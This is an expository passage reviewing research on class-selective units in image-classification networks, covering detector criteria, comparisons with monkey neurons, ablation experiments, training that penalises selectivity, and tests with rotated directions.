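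Gale and colleagues emphasise this last figure, the share of images above the threshold that belong to other classes. They call it a false-alarm rate, although it differs from the rate defined above. They report that it was at least 96% for every unit they tested and over 99% for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91. The 99% figure cannot be quite right. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of the other images, or about 65,000, can exceed the threshold, and they would make up at most about 98% of all the images above it, including the monarchs.

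Even 98% sounds worse than it is. A unit that responded to every monarch and to only 1% of other images would have an informedness of 0.99, yet 85% of the images that activated it would not be monarchs. Its false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.2% for half of those images to be monarchs. So these units carry a lot of information about their class, but they don't meet the requirement of a local code that one unit alone be enough to tell that a monarch is present.

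For each unit, the researchers also showed five or six people 100 computer-generated images that strongly activated it and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the people said yes for 4.3% of the units in the last filter layer and 59.3% of those in the output layer. Every output unit stands for a class by design, so the test evidently misses many class units, but that can explain only part of the gap between the layers.

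### Bus units from Network Dissection

AlexNet is an old design, so Gale and colleagues also tested 49 units from newer networks. Network Dissection had labelled these units as bus detectors because their activity overlapped with outlined buses. The test used 100 images from each ImageNet class. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 images showed buses. For each network, the table shows the unit with the highest overlap score (two units tied in VGG-16) and the precision among the top 100 images.

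| Network and training set | Mean response to buses | Mean response to other images | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, Places | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The first unit had no buses among its top 100 images, even though it overlapped with buses better than any other unit in its network. None of the other 48 units had a precision above 0.58. Still, a random 100 images would include 0.3 buses on average, so the VGG-16 unit detected them at well over 100 times the chance rate. Some of its apparent errors may be correct detections, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label, and a picture labelled "traffic light" may have a bus in it.

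Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They believe the most selective units respond to unknown features weakly correlated with a class. They also admit that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest that a reasonable standard might require more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

Even this standard is ambiguous. The unit in the worked example has 40 hits and 10 misses, so it passes the first half. It fails the second half if one counts images (40 hits against 500 false alarms) but passes if one compares rates (80% against 1%). The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues present as an object detector has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, or an informedness of 0.71. The monarch unit that Gale and colleagues refuse to call a detector has a higher informedness, 0.82. The two groups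 disagree more about how good a unit must be to count as a detector than about how units behave.

### Selectivity by depth

The measures agree better on where selective units are. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, surveyed the five filter layers of VGG-M, a network trained on ImageNet. They took the 100 images that activated each unit most and counted the different classes among them:

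index = (100 − number of classes) / 99

The index is 1 if all 100 images belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different class. It was low in the early layers, except for a few units, such as one for digital clocks in the second layer. About 5% of units in the third layer were fairly selective. In the fifth, more than half scored above 0.6, and about 20% had fewer than 20 classes among their top images. Colour selectivity fell with depth, from about 40% of units in the first layer to about 20% in the deeper layers.

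A score of 0.6 can still mean weak selectivity, because the top 100 images can come from 40 classes, with two or three images each. The unit in the worked example has a selectivity index of 0.98, but it would score only about 0.1 on this measure if its false alarms were spread randomly over the other classes. Rafegas and colleagues suggest that high scores may indicate a local code and low scores a distributed one. But their index uses only the strongest responses, so it cannot show whether a unit misses most of its class.

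The selectivity index based on mean responses also rises with depth. In the AlexNet that Gale and colleagues studied, it averaged 0.49 in the last filter layer and about 0.85 in the two layers after it. But the index for each unit's second-best class was almost as high on average, at 0.46 and about 0.83, so much of the increase reflects units responding to fewer images rather than preferring a single class.

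In ResNet-50, the way selectivity changes during training also depends on depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, calculated the selectivity index throughout training on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's main blocks during the first pass through the images. Over the next few passes, it fell quickly in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last. Selectivity in a finished network's early blocks is thus much lower than it was at its peak early in training.

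### Network units and monkey neurons

Neuroscientists often use "selectivity" to mean lifetime sparseness, which does not involve classes at all. In 2011 Sidney Lehky and colleagues published an analysis of 674 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, which had viewed 806 pictures of objects. They measured both lifetime and population sparseness by kurtosis, which is higher for sparser responses:

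kurtosis = mean of (response − mean response)⁴ / variance² − 3

In that analysis, the monkeys' single cells had an average selectivity of 3.5, while the population's response to one picture had a much higher average sparseness of 12.5 (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017, *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*).

The order was reversed in image classifiers. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, showed nearly the same pictures to AlexNet and VGG-16 and selected the 674 units with the strongest peak responses in each of the last three layers. Population sparseness was similar to the monkeys', but single-unit selectivity exceeded it in every layer. Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, found the same order in most of the last seven layers of VGG-19.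 Network units therefore seem more selective than we would expect from their population sparseness.

A few very selective units can dominate an average, so a high average kurtosis does not mean that the typical unit is highly selective. A unit that responds to only one picture in 806, for example, has a kurtosis of about 800. Tripp traced much of the sparseness in the two networks to units that were very rarely active, while the rest were active more often than average.

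The comparison also depends on how the responses are scaled. When Dong and Hu divided each unit's responses by its mean, population sparseness came out higher than selectivity, as in the monkeys. They suspected that noise caused this, because kurtosis raises deviations to the fourth power. A different measure, based only on the largest responses, put selectivity higher with or without the scaling. The selectivity they measured in VGG-19's filter layers did not level off until they used more than 10,000 images, far more than the monkeys saw.

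The monkey figures may be misleading too. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) examined recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex. If a sparse code uses different cells for different images, the population's responses to two images should be uncorrelated on average, but the average correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.98 because mostly the same cells responded strongly to every image. Such a population can look sparse even if its cells are not selective, as in the ten-unit layer where one unit responded to every image.

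Kurtosis does not depend on what the images show. The unit in the worked example has a kurtosis of about 88, and would have the same value if its 540 images had nothing in common. The comparison with monkeys is about how often units respond strongly, so it offers little evidence about concept units.

### When a class is the wrong target

Supporters of concept units can reasonably reply that a unit with low scores may detect a part or texture that several classes share. Suppose a unit responds to every picture with a wheel and to nothing else, and that all the pictures in 30 of the 1,000 classes, and no others, show wheels. Tested as a detector of school buses, the unit would have a selectivity index of 0.94 and an informedness of 0.97, but 97% of the images that activated it would not be school buses. A perfect wheel detector would thus have scores much like those of the monarch units. A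 unit can also be narrower than a class. Zhou and colleagues noted that each of their object units seemed to respond most strongly to a particular appearance of its object. If so, it would miss many other examples of that object.

This reply explains how a concept unit could score poorly, but it does not establish that the monarch unit is a concept unit. To establish that, someone would have to name the shared feature and show that the unit responds to it reliably across classes. Otherwise, someone could call any low-scoring unit a concept unit by claiming that it detects a feature nobody has labelled.

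Another problem is that the experimenter chooses the threshold, and the network may use a different one. The next layer's rectifier also acts as a threshold. If a unit there received input only from the monarch unit, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −60, it would output zero for every response below 60. Another unit might apply a much lower threshold to the same input. In practice, the cut-off also depends on the unit's other inputs, so a response too weak to activate the unit alone may do so in combination with them.

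The final class scores have no such cut-off, so weak responses count too. For a unit that feeds into them directly, one could ask how much of its total activity comes from the class. The monarch unit with 59 monarchs in its top 60 has a selectivity index of 0.92, so its mean response to monarchs is 24 times its mean response to other images. But the other images are so numerous that monarchs account for only about 4% of its total activity. (This unit actually feeds into another hidden layer, which could filter out some of the weak responses.)

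### What a fair test would fix in advance

The cure for most of these problems is to settle the following points before calculating any scores.

- **The concept.** It can be a part, texture or group of classes, but the experimenter should choose it using different images from those in the test. The random unit with an index of 0.78 shows what can happen otherwise.
- **The images.** Labels should cover everything in each picture, including the background, and the concept should be about as common as it is in the network's normal input.
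- **The response.** The experimenter should say whether a unit's score for an image is the maximum or the mean of its map. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, for instance, use the mean.
- **The threshold.** It should come from the next layer's weights or from separate images, unless the measure uses the full range of responses.
- **The pass mark.** A unit that is meant to form a local code needs few misses and few wrong images above its threshold. One that is meant to contribute to a distributed code only needs to be informative.

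The choice of measure matters as well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by introducing errors into the labels. One test removed the label from a random half of the images that had it, which makes the concept too narrow, as when someone describes a cat unit as a detector of black cats. The other added the label to an equal number of random images that lacked it, which makes the concept too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Applying these tests to the unit in the worked example gives the following results.

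| Label covers | Selectivity index | Share of active images with the label | Informedness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 class images | 0.98 | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| A random 25 of them | 0.97 | 3.7% | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| The 50 and 50 random others | 0.95 | 7.5% | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The selectivity index hardly changes in either test. The share of active images does not fall when the label is too broad, and informedness does not fall when the label is too narrow. Only the ordinary correlation between the unit's response and the label gets clearly worse in both tests.

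Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in real units from vision and language models. The share of top images that have the label failed the test with extra labels. The difference between mean responses, m1 − m2, which equals informedness for an on-off unit, failed the test with missing labels. Most failures occurred when the concept was rare, as any single class is in ImageNet. Only five measures clearly passed both tests, including correlation and the overlap score that Network Dissection uses. The overlap score's pass counts against the critics, but passing is only a minimum requirement and does not justify Network Dissection's low cut-off of 0.04.

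They also tested how well each measure identified the right description for units whose role was already known, such as a classifier's output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88, the overlap score 0.81, the difference between means 0.70 and the share of top images 0.67.

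## What networks lose when selective units are removed

Researchers test whether a network uses a selective unit by switching the unit off and measuring how much worse the network performs. They call this ablation, or sometimes a lesion, a term from brain research.

### Ways to switch a unit off

The experimenter usually sets the unit's whole activation map to zero, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and tests the network on photographs outside its training set. Retraining afterwards would defeat the purpose because, as Bau and colleagues note, engineers who compress networks can remove many units and then recover the lost accuracy with further training.

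Setting a unit to zero can cause errors even when the unit carries no information about the picture. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to every picture, and its weights turn this into 5 points for "dog" and 2 points for "cat". Setting the unit to zero lowers the "dog" score by 3 points relative to "cat" on every picture, so the network will mistake some dogs for cats. Fixing the unit at its mean response, which is also 10, would change nothing. A unit with a large but unselective response can therefore look essential when it is set to zero, especially if the later layers never received a zero from it in training.

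Replacing a unit's activity with its mean can be just as unnatural as replacing it with zero. A unit that responds with 10 to one picture in ten and with 0 to the rest has a mean of 1, which it never produces, while 0 is its usual output. This may explain why Morcos and colleagues found, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, that using the mean did significantly more damage than using zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They used zeros in all their other experiments.

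The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on whether accuracy is calculated for each class or across all classes. If a network sorts scenes into 365 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers its accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points without affecting anything else, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the unit hardly mattered.

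### Why a harmless removal proves little

Suppose two identical units detect lamps, and each adds 3 points to the score for "lamp", while the next best class has 2 points. Removing either unit lowers the lamp score from 6 to 3, but the network still answers "lamp". If both are removed, the score falls to 0 and the network no longer recognises the lamp. Testing accuracy after removing one unit at a time would therefore make each unit look useless. Measuring the lamp score instead would reveal part of their contribution.

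Training can create such copies. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could compensate by storing the same information in several units, but would need only enough copies to withstand the loss of that share. They tested this on small networks that had learned random labels for handwritten digits, with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%. The networks lost little accuracy until the experimenters had removed about the same share of units as dropout had, and then accuracy fell quickly.

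Later layers can also compensate without retraining. For example, a lamp might send an input of 3 to a backup unit while the main lamp unit responds with 3 and inhibits the backup by the same amount, so the backup's total input is zero and it does not respond. When the experimenter removes the main unit, the inhibition disappears, the backup responds with 3, and the lamp score may not change. The experimenter might then conclude that the network did not use the main unit, even though the intact network used it on every lamp.

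Removing many units together reduces the problem of duplicates but makes the damage harder to trace. Wang and colleagues deleted random units from every layer of a face network. The network still identified faces well after losing 10% of its units but failed after losing 70%. They point out that information loss accumulates from layer to layer.

### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues, then at DeepMind, studied a small fully connected network that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They first compared networks that had learned real patterns with those that had memorised their training pictures. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the labels, so a photograph of a truck might be labelled "frog". They then removed more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on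 the training pictures, because shuffled labels can't be predicted for new pictures.

As units were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to removal correlated at 0.91 with accuracy on new pictures.

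The researchers attribute this to memorising taking up more of a network's capacity, which makes a random removal more likely to hit something the network needs. This is plausible, but it fits both views of what units represent. A network could withstand removals because it spreads information over many weakly selective units, or because it has several concept units for each important concept.

In their next experiment, they calculated each unit's class selectivity index, removed the unit, and measured the change in the network's loss on new pictures. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

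Depth explains some of the negative correlation. Class selectivity rises towards the output, while removals do more damage in early layers, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity had no effect within any of them. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. Early units detect things like edges, which nearly every class needs, so one would expect important early units to have low class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units that were highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones, so selectivity for a feature can evidently matter even where selectivity for a class does not.

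The lack of a relationship in the later layers is harder to explain away, and is good evidence that a unit's class selectivity does not predict how much overall performance depends on that unit alone. But selective units could still be important as a group, because duplicates could compensate when only one is removed. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single removals in 2018, then removed units cumulatively and found signs that selectivity was beneficial. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for classes, and acknowledged that their results might not apply to units selective for features.

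### Losses on particular classes

Some of the developers of Network Dissection replied within months. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed single units from versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the change in accuracy for each class. The networks were trained to recognize either the 1,000 ImageNet classes or 365 types of scene from Places.

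One unit in the last filter layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. These two classes account for roughly half of the overall loss. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit for wheels lowered accuracy on classes in which wheels are important.

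For more than half of the units in the last filter layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

The largest loss among 365 classes is partly due to chance, however. Suppose removing a unit changed the answer for a random 8% of photographs, half of them for better and half for worse. With 200 test photographs per class, the average class would lose and gain about eight correct answers, but the worst-affected class would typically lose about 6 percentage points. Chance cannot easily explain losses of 23 or 50 points, or the close match between the damaged classes and what the units respond to. When the researchers removed random mixtures of units, the largest losses were smaller.

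Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to hurt the class it affected most. A unit's overlap with a labelled concept also predicted the size of this largest class loss, though less strongly. The researchers suggest that concept units spread their contribution over many classes, as a bed unit would if it helped to recognise bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms.

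They then tried to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others trained from different random starting weights. Using only each unit's overlap with Broden's labelled concepts, it predicted the right class for 38.7% of units. A random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time, though a guess that favoured fragile classes would do better. What a unit responds to is therefore a useful guide to what the network will lose without it, but the prediction was wrong for most units.

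To study groups of units, the researchers removed units one after another, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference. This procedure can miss exact duplicates, because removing only one copy doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy, so neither copy is likely to be chosen.

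These results resolve much of the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues. Both groups found that no single unit matters much to overall accuracy. They disagree about whether that makes selective units unimportant, and the losses on particular classes are strong evidence that it does not. The same objection applies to *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019), which concluded that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network generalises. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found units that mattered only to specific classes, but also units that mattered to most classes and units that did not matter at all.

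How much one unit matters also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout that switched off half of the units in its last filter layer at each step. Removing single units from that layer then did far less damage to any class, and many fewer of its units matched a concept. The network's overall accuracy was only 2 points lower. Removing single units from the layer before it, which had no dropout, did more damage than in the ordinary network, apparently because the network had come to rely more on single units there.

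### Removing four, 20 or 492 units

Bau and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison on the VGG-16 scene network. For each of its 365 classes, they ranked the 512 units in the last filter layer by how much damage removing each one alone caused. They then removed either the most important units together or all the others. They ranked the units on training photographs and tested on new ones, so units that had seemed important by chance could not inflate the results.

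The measure was balanced accuracy at telling one class from all the rest, where guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for ski resorts, along with accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing scores 0.27%.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Four most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
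| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63 of the 100 test photographs of ski resorts. It would recognise about 28 without the four units, and about seven without the 20 most important.

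The pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This is very strong evidence that the network depends on only about 4% of the layer's units to recognise any one class. It also suggests that duplicate units did not badly distort the ranking. If a class had depended mainly on pairs of identical units, both copies would have ranked low, and removing the 492 lowest-ranked units would have done much more harm.

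The balanced accuracy of 77.7% after removing 492 units is compatible with many false alarms. The network could have recognised 55 ski resorts and made almost no false alarms, or recognised 90 but mistaken about 12,600 of the 36,400 other photographs for ski resorts. Many false alarms are plausible because overall accuracy fell to 2.1%. The experiment therefore shows that the remaining 20 units carry useful information about ski resorts, but not that they can identify them as well as the whole network.

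Dependence on 20 units is not a local code, because the network needs several units to recognise a ski resort and many of those units also serve other classes. Bau and colleagues counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important. The units with the highest counts matched concepts best, while those important to only one class or none matched less well. This supports the idea that scene networks combine nameable objects, but also the distributed view that each unit contributes to many classes.

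Removing the snow unit shows that later layers use its response, but not that they rely on its response to snow in particular. Setting the unit's map to zero also removes its weak responses to clouds, white walls and anything else. A better test would remove the response only where the picture shows snow, then only where it doesn't, and compare the losses.

Bau and colleagues also tested the role of units without switching any off. They altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network misclassify them. When the network mistook an altered photograph of a ski resort for a bedroom, responses fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture contained none of these. Across 1,000 altered images, the units whose responses changed most were those that mattered most to the original class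 and the wrong one. These changes could be a side effect of how the images were altered, but they are consistent with the results of removing units.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show what happens when a network loses a unit it has come to rely on, but not whether it needed to develop such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos approached this second question by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

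loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The classification loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The mean selectivity is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so reducing selectivity lowers the loss. With α at −1, for example, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. A positive α rewards selectivity instead.

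They trained 20 networks at each setting. They used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, to train ResNet-18s, and CIFAR-10 to train ResNet-20s and networks similar to VGG-16.

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
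| ResNet-20 | by a factor of about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| Similar to VGG-16 | by a factor of 5 | 0.5 points lower |
| Similar to VGG-16 | by a factor of 10 | about 1 point lower |

An index of 0.35 means that a unit responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. At 0.12, it responds only 27% more strongly. The ResNet-18 could therefore lose most of its class selectivity without becoming less accurate, although accuracy began to drop when the mean index fell below about 0.10.

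Even the smallest reward for selectivity significantly lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, and the largest cut it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos found that most units were still active for at least 80% of pictures after accuracy had clearly declined, so the networks had not raised the selectivity index simply by making units silent for most pictures.

A network might lower its selectivity index without changing what its units represent. For example, a unit with a mean response of 3 to its preferred class and 1 to the other classes has an index of 0.5. If training adds 5 to all its responses, the means become 8 and 6, and the index falls to 0.14. The next layer can subtract the 5, so no information is lost. A network could also move its selectivity from single units to combinations of them.

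Leavitt and Morcos tested for both by searching each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity, after subtracting each combination's lowest value. The selectivity they recovered this way also fell as the penalty grew, so hidden selectivity cannot fully explain the results. In the last two filter layers, however, the recoverable selectivity was about the same with any penalty, which suggests that information about classes was still available near the output, but in combinations of units.

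A few units may also remain selective despite the low averages. A unit for a part that ten of the 200 classes share would have an index of 0.91, so the penalty discourages such units as well as units for single classes. But a layer with a mean of 0.12 could still have 13% of its units at this level if the rest were at zero. The ResNet-20 could have far fewer, since its mean fell to about 0.01.

The experiment is convincing evidence that these designs can classify pictures well with very little class selectivity in single units. It does not show that ordinary networks make no use of their selective units. A network trained under the penalty had to represent its classes another way, whereas the AlexNet that lost its bed unit had learned to depend on that unit. The title's word "harmful" fits the ResNet-18 result best, because reducing selectivity improved accuracy only in that network.

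### Removing units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

Groups of selective units particularly interest brain researchers because human visual cortex has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and damage to these regions can selectively impair recognition. Katharina Dobs, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues looked for a similar division in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks optimized for face* (2025), which reuses their training sets, describes one such network, a VGG-16 whose classes include 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. In MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Kanwisher explains that the networks separated themselves into parts for faces and for objects, although nothing in their design favoured this. However, the training included a large face task, which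 strongly favoured the development of a part for faces.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) removed that reason by training an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without labels. Training rewarded the network for giving similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph, while keeping the parts of its output as independent of one another as possible. They then showed it the kind of pictures neuroscientists use to locate selective regions in the brain, and identified separate groups of units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or words. In one late layer, these groups together made up 35.7% of the units, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network.

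To measure recognition, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output to identify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 61.5% of pictures on average. They then set all the units in one group to zero across every layer and recorded how much accuracy fell for each class.

| Group removed | Classes among the most affected |
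|---|---|
| Faces | dog breeds, seat belts, cradles |
| Bodies | animals, clothing |
| Scenes | places, large objects |
| Words | insects, padlocks, wallets, dust jackets |

Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes that depended on them most, while removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points. The researchers chose these classes using separate pictures, so the way they were chosen cannot explain the difference. Over all 1,000 classes, the losses from removing different groups of units were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

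The more strongly a class activated a group of units, the more accuracy it lost when the group was removed. The correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57, so activation accounts for about a third of the variation in losses. When Prince and colleagues removed random groups of the same size, the correlation was close to zero. The class-specific losses therefore came from removing units with similar responses, not just from removing many units. Silencing the face units in earlier layers also reduced a later layer's response to faces more than its response to other pictures.

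Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found that face and scene units in other networks trained without labels share many response preferences with the matching brain regions. This makes it less likely that the groups are peculiar to one AlexNet, but it doesn't show how the networks use these units.

The removals by Prince and colleagues are strong evidence that networks use groups of selective units for different kinds of picture. They are much weaker evidence about single units, because each removal affected a whole group across many layers, and a group could work as a distributed code in which no member is reliable alone. The group names are also too narrow. ImageNet has no class for faces, and dog breeds were among the classes most impaired by removing the "face" units. A dog's face resembles a person's,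 so these units may respond to something broader than human faces, or the network may use their weaker responses to tell dogs apart.

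## Whether a network's own units are special among directions

Researchers who label single units or switch them off assume that units are the right parts of a layer to study. But a unit is only one of infinitely many directions in a layer, each a weighted combination of units. If a random combination looks as much like a lamp detector as the best single unit does, researchers find concept units only because they look at single units.

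### What a rotation does to a layer

Two units' responses to a picture can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with one axis for each unit. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the point in place but gives it new coordinates, each a mixture of the old ones. The mixed code for lamps and dogs came from such a rotation. A layer of 256 units works the same way in 256 dimensions.

In a network without rectifiers, such a rotation makes no difference to the output. Let x be the picture, W₁ the weights into a layer, W₂ the weights out of it, Q a rotation, and Qᵀ the opposite rotation, which undoes Q. Then

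(W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The rotated network gives every picture the same scores as the original, so both have the same training loss. Weight decay doesn't favour either network, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. So training would not favour networks whose concepts line up with units.

A rectifier breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −1, which the rectifier turns into 3 and 0. Rotating the totals by 45 degrees first would give 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so the rectifier leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. The rotated network therefore computes something different. Only simpler changes, such as reordering or rescaling the units, are still harmless.

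The rectifier also gives the units' axes a role that no other direction has. It sets negative totals to zero, so when only one unit has a positive total, that unit alone represents the picture. With three units, Klindt and colleagues count three such cases among the eight possible patterns of positive and negative totals.

This may cause units to differ from other directions after training, but it doesn't guarantee that a unit's axis corresponds to anything a person could name. An experimenter can still rotate a layer's responses after the rectifier without changing the network's output, as long as the next stage first rotates them back.

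### Random directions and the rotation test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, challenged the practice of interpreting units by the images that activate them most. They used a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit they examined, they found the held-out images that activated it most. They then did the same for random directions, ranking the images by a randomly weighted sum of the activations of a layer's units. The top images for a unit had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom of a digit, but so did the top images for a random direction. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the layer's activity as a whole, not in its individual units.

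Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, without independent raters or counts. Coherent top images are also weak evidence that a direction represents a single concept. Suppose a direction gives a dog unit a weight of 0.8 and a lamp unit 0.6, each unit's response can reach 10, and dogs and lamps rarely appear together. Pictures of dogs then score up to 8 and pictures of lamps up to 6. If enough pictures of dogs score above 6, all the top images show dogs, although the direction mixes two concepts. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not explain how the layer behaves on inputs other than the top images.

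Bau and colleagues designed a stricter test for *Network Dissection*. If most directions match some concept, rotating a layer should change which concepts it detects but not how many. If training lines up concepts with units, rotation should reduce the number. They took the 256 units in the last filter layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, applied a random rotation, and scored the 256 new directions as if they were units. This produced the 80% drop in the number of distinct concepts. When they tried partial rotations, the number fell further as the rotation increased.

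The rotation cannot affect the network's accuracy if the next stage undoes it. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated responses directly. They kept the filter layers of an AlexNet fixed and retrained its upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. The upper layers can therefore classify scenes without units that match concepts. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects. Both networks lost many of their concepts, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

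They also compared the best unit for a concept with the best rotated direction. For most of the concepts they show, the unit had both the higher overlap score and the more convincing top images. For heads, the rotated direction's top images looked highly consistent, but its overlap score over the whole collection was lower than the unit's. Inspecting the top images by eye, as was done in 2013, would not have revealed this difference.

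The rotation test is strong evidence against the idea that any direction is as good as a unit, at least for AlexNet and the concepts in Broden. The result may not hold equally for every network design. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, which would explain why their AlexNet with batch normalisation had fewer detectors. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because each one mixes all 256 units in arbitrary proportions, so the test does not show how units compare with carefully chosen directions.

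### Counterparts in other networks and in brains

If a layer's axes were arbitrary, networks that started from different random weights should end up with different axes. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. The researchers then correlated each unit's responses with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. They paired the units twice, once by taking each unit's best match and once by allowing each unit only one partner.

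Many units had nearly perfect counterparts. In the first layer, the correlations between best matches ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. If the second network's 96 first-layer units were a random rotation of the first network's, and the units were uncorrelated and equally variable, a typical unit's best match would have a correlation of about 0.27. The observed correlations were far above this level for the best pairs and close to it for the worst.

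Matches were closest on average in the first layer and poorest in the fourth. This limits what the matches show about concept units, since first-layer units detect simple things like edges and colours. Using mutual information instead, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave similar pairs.

Matches were often much worse when each unit could have only one partner. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, one of the six will have an almost unrelated partner. They also found small groups of units that covered the same set of directions in different networks but divided it along different axes. They concluded that the networks mix a local code with a slightly distributed one.

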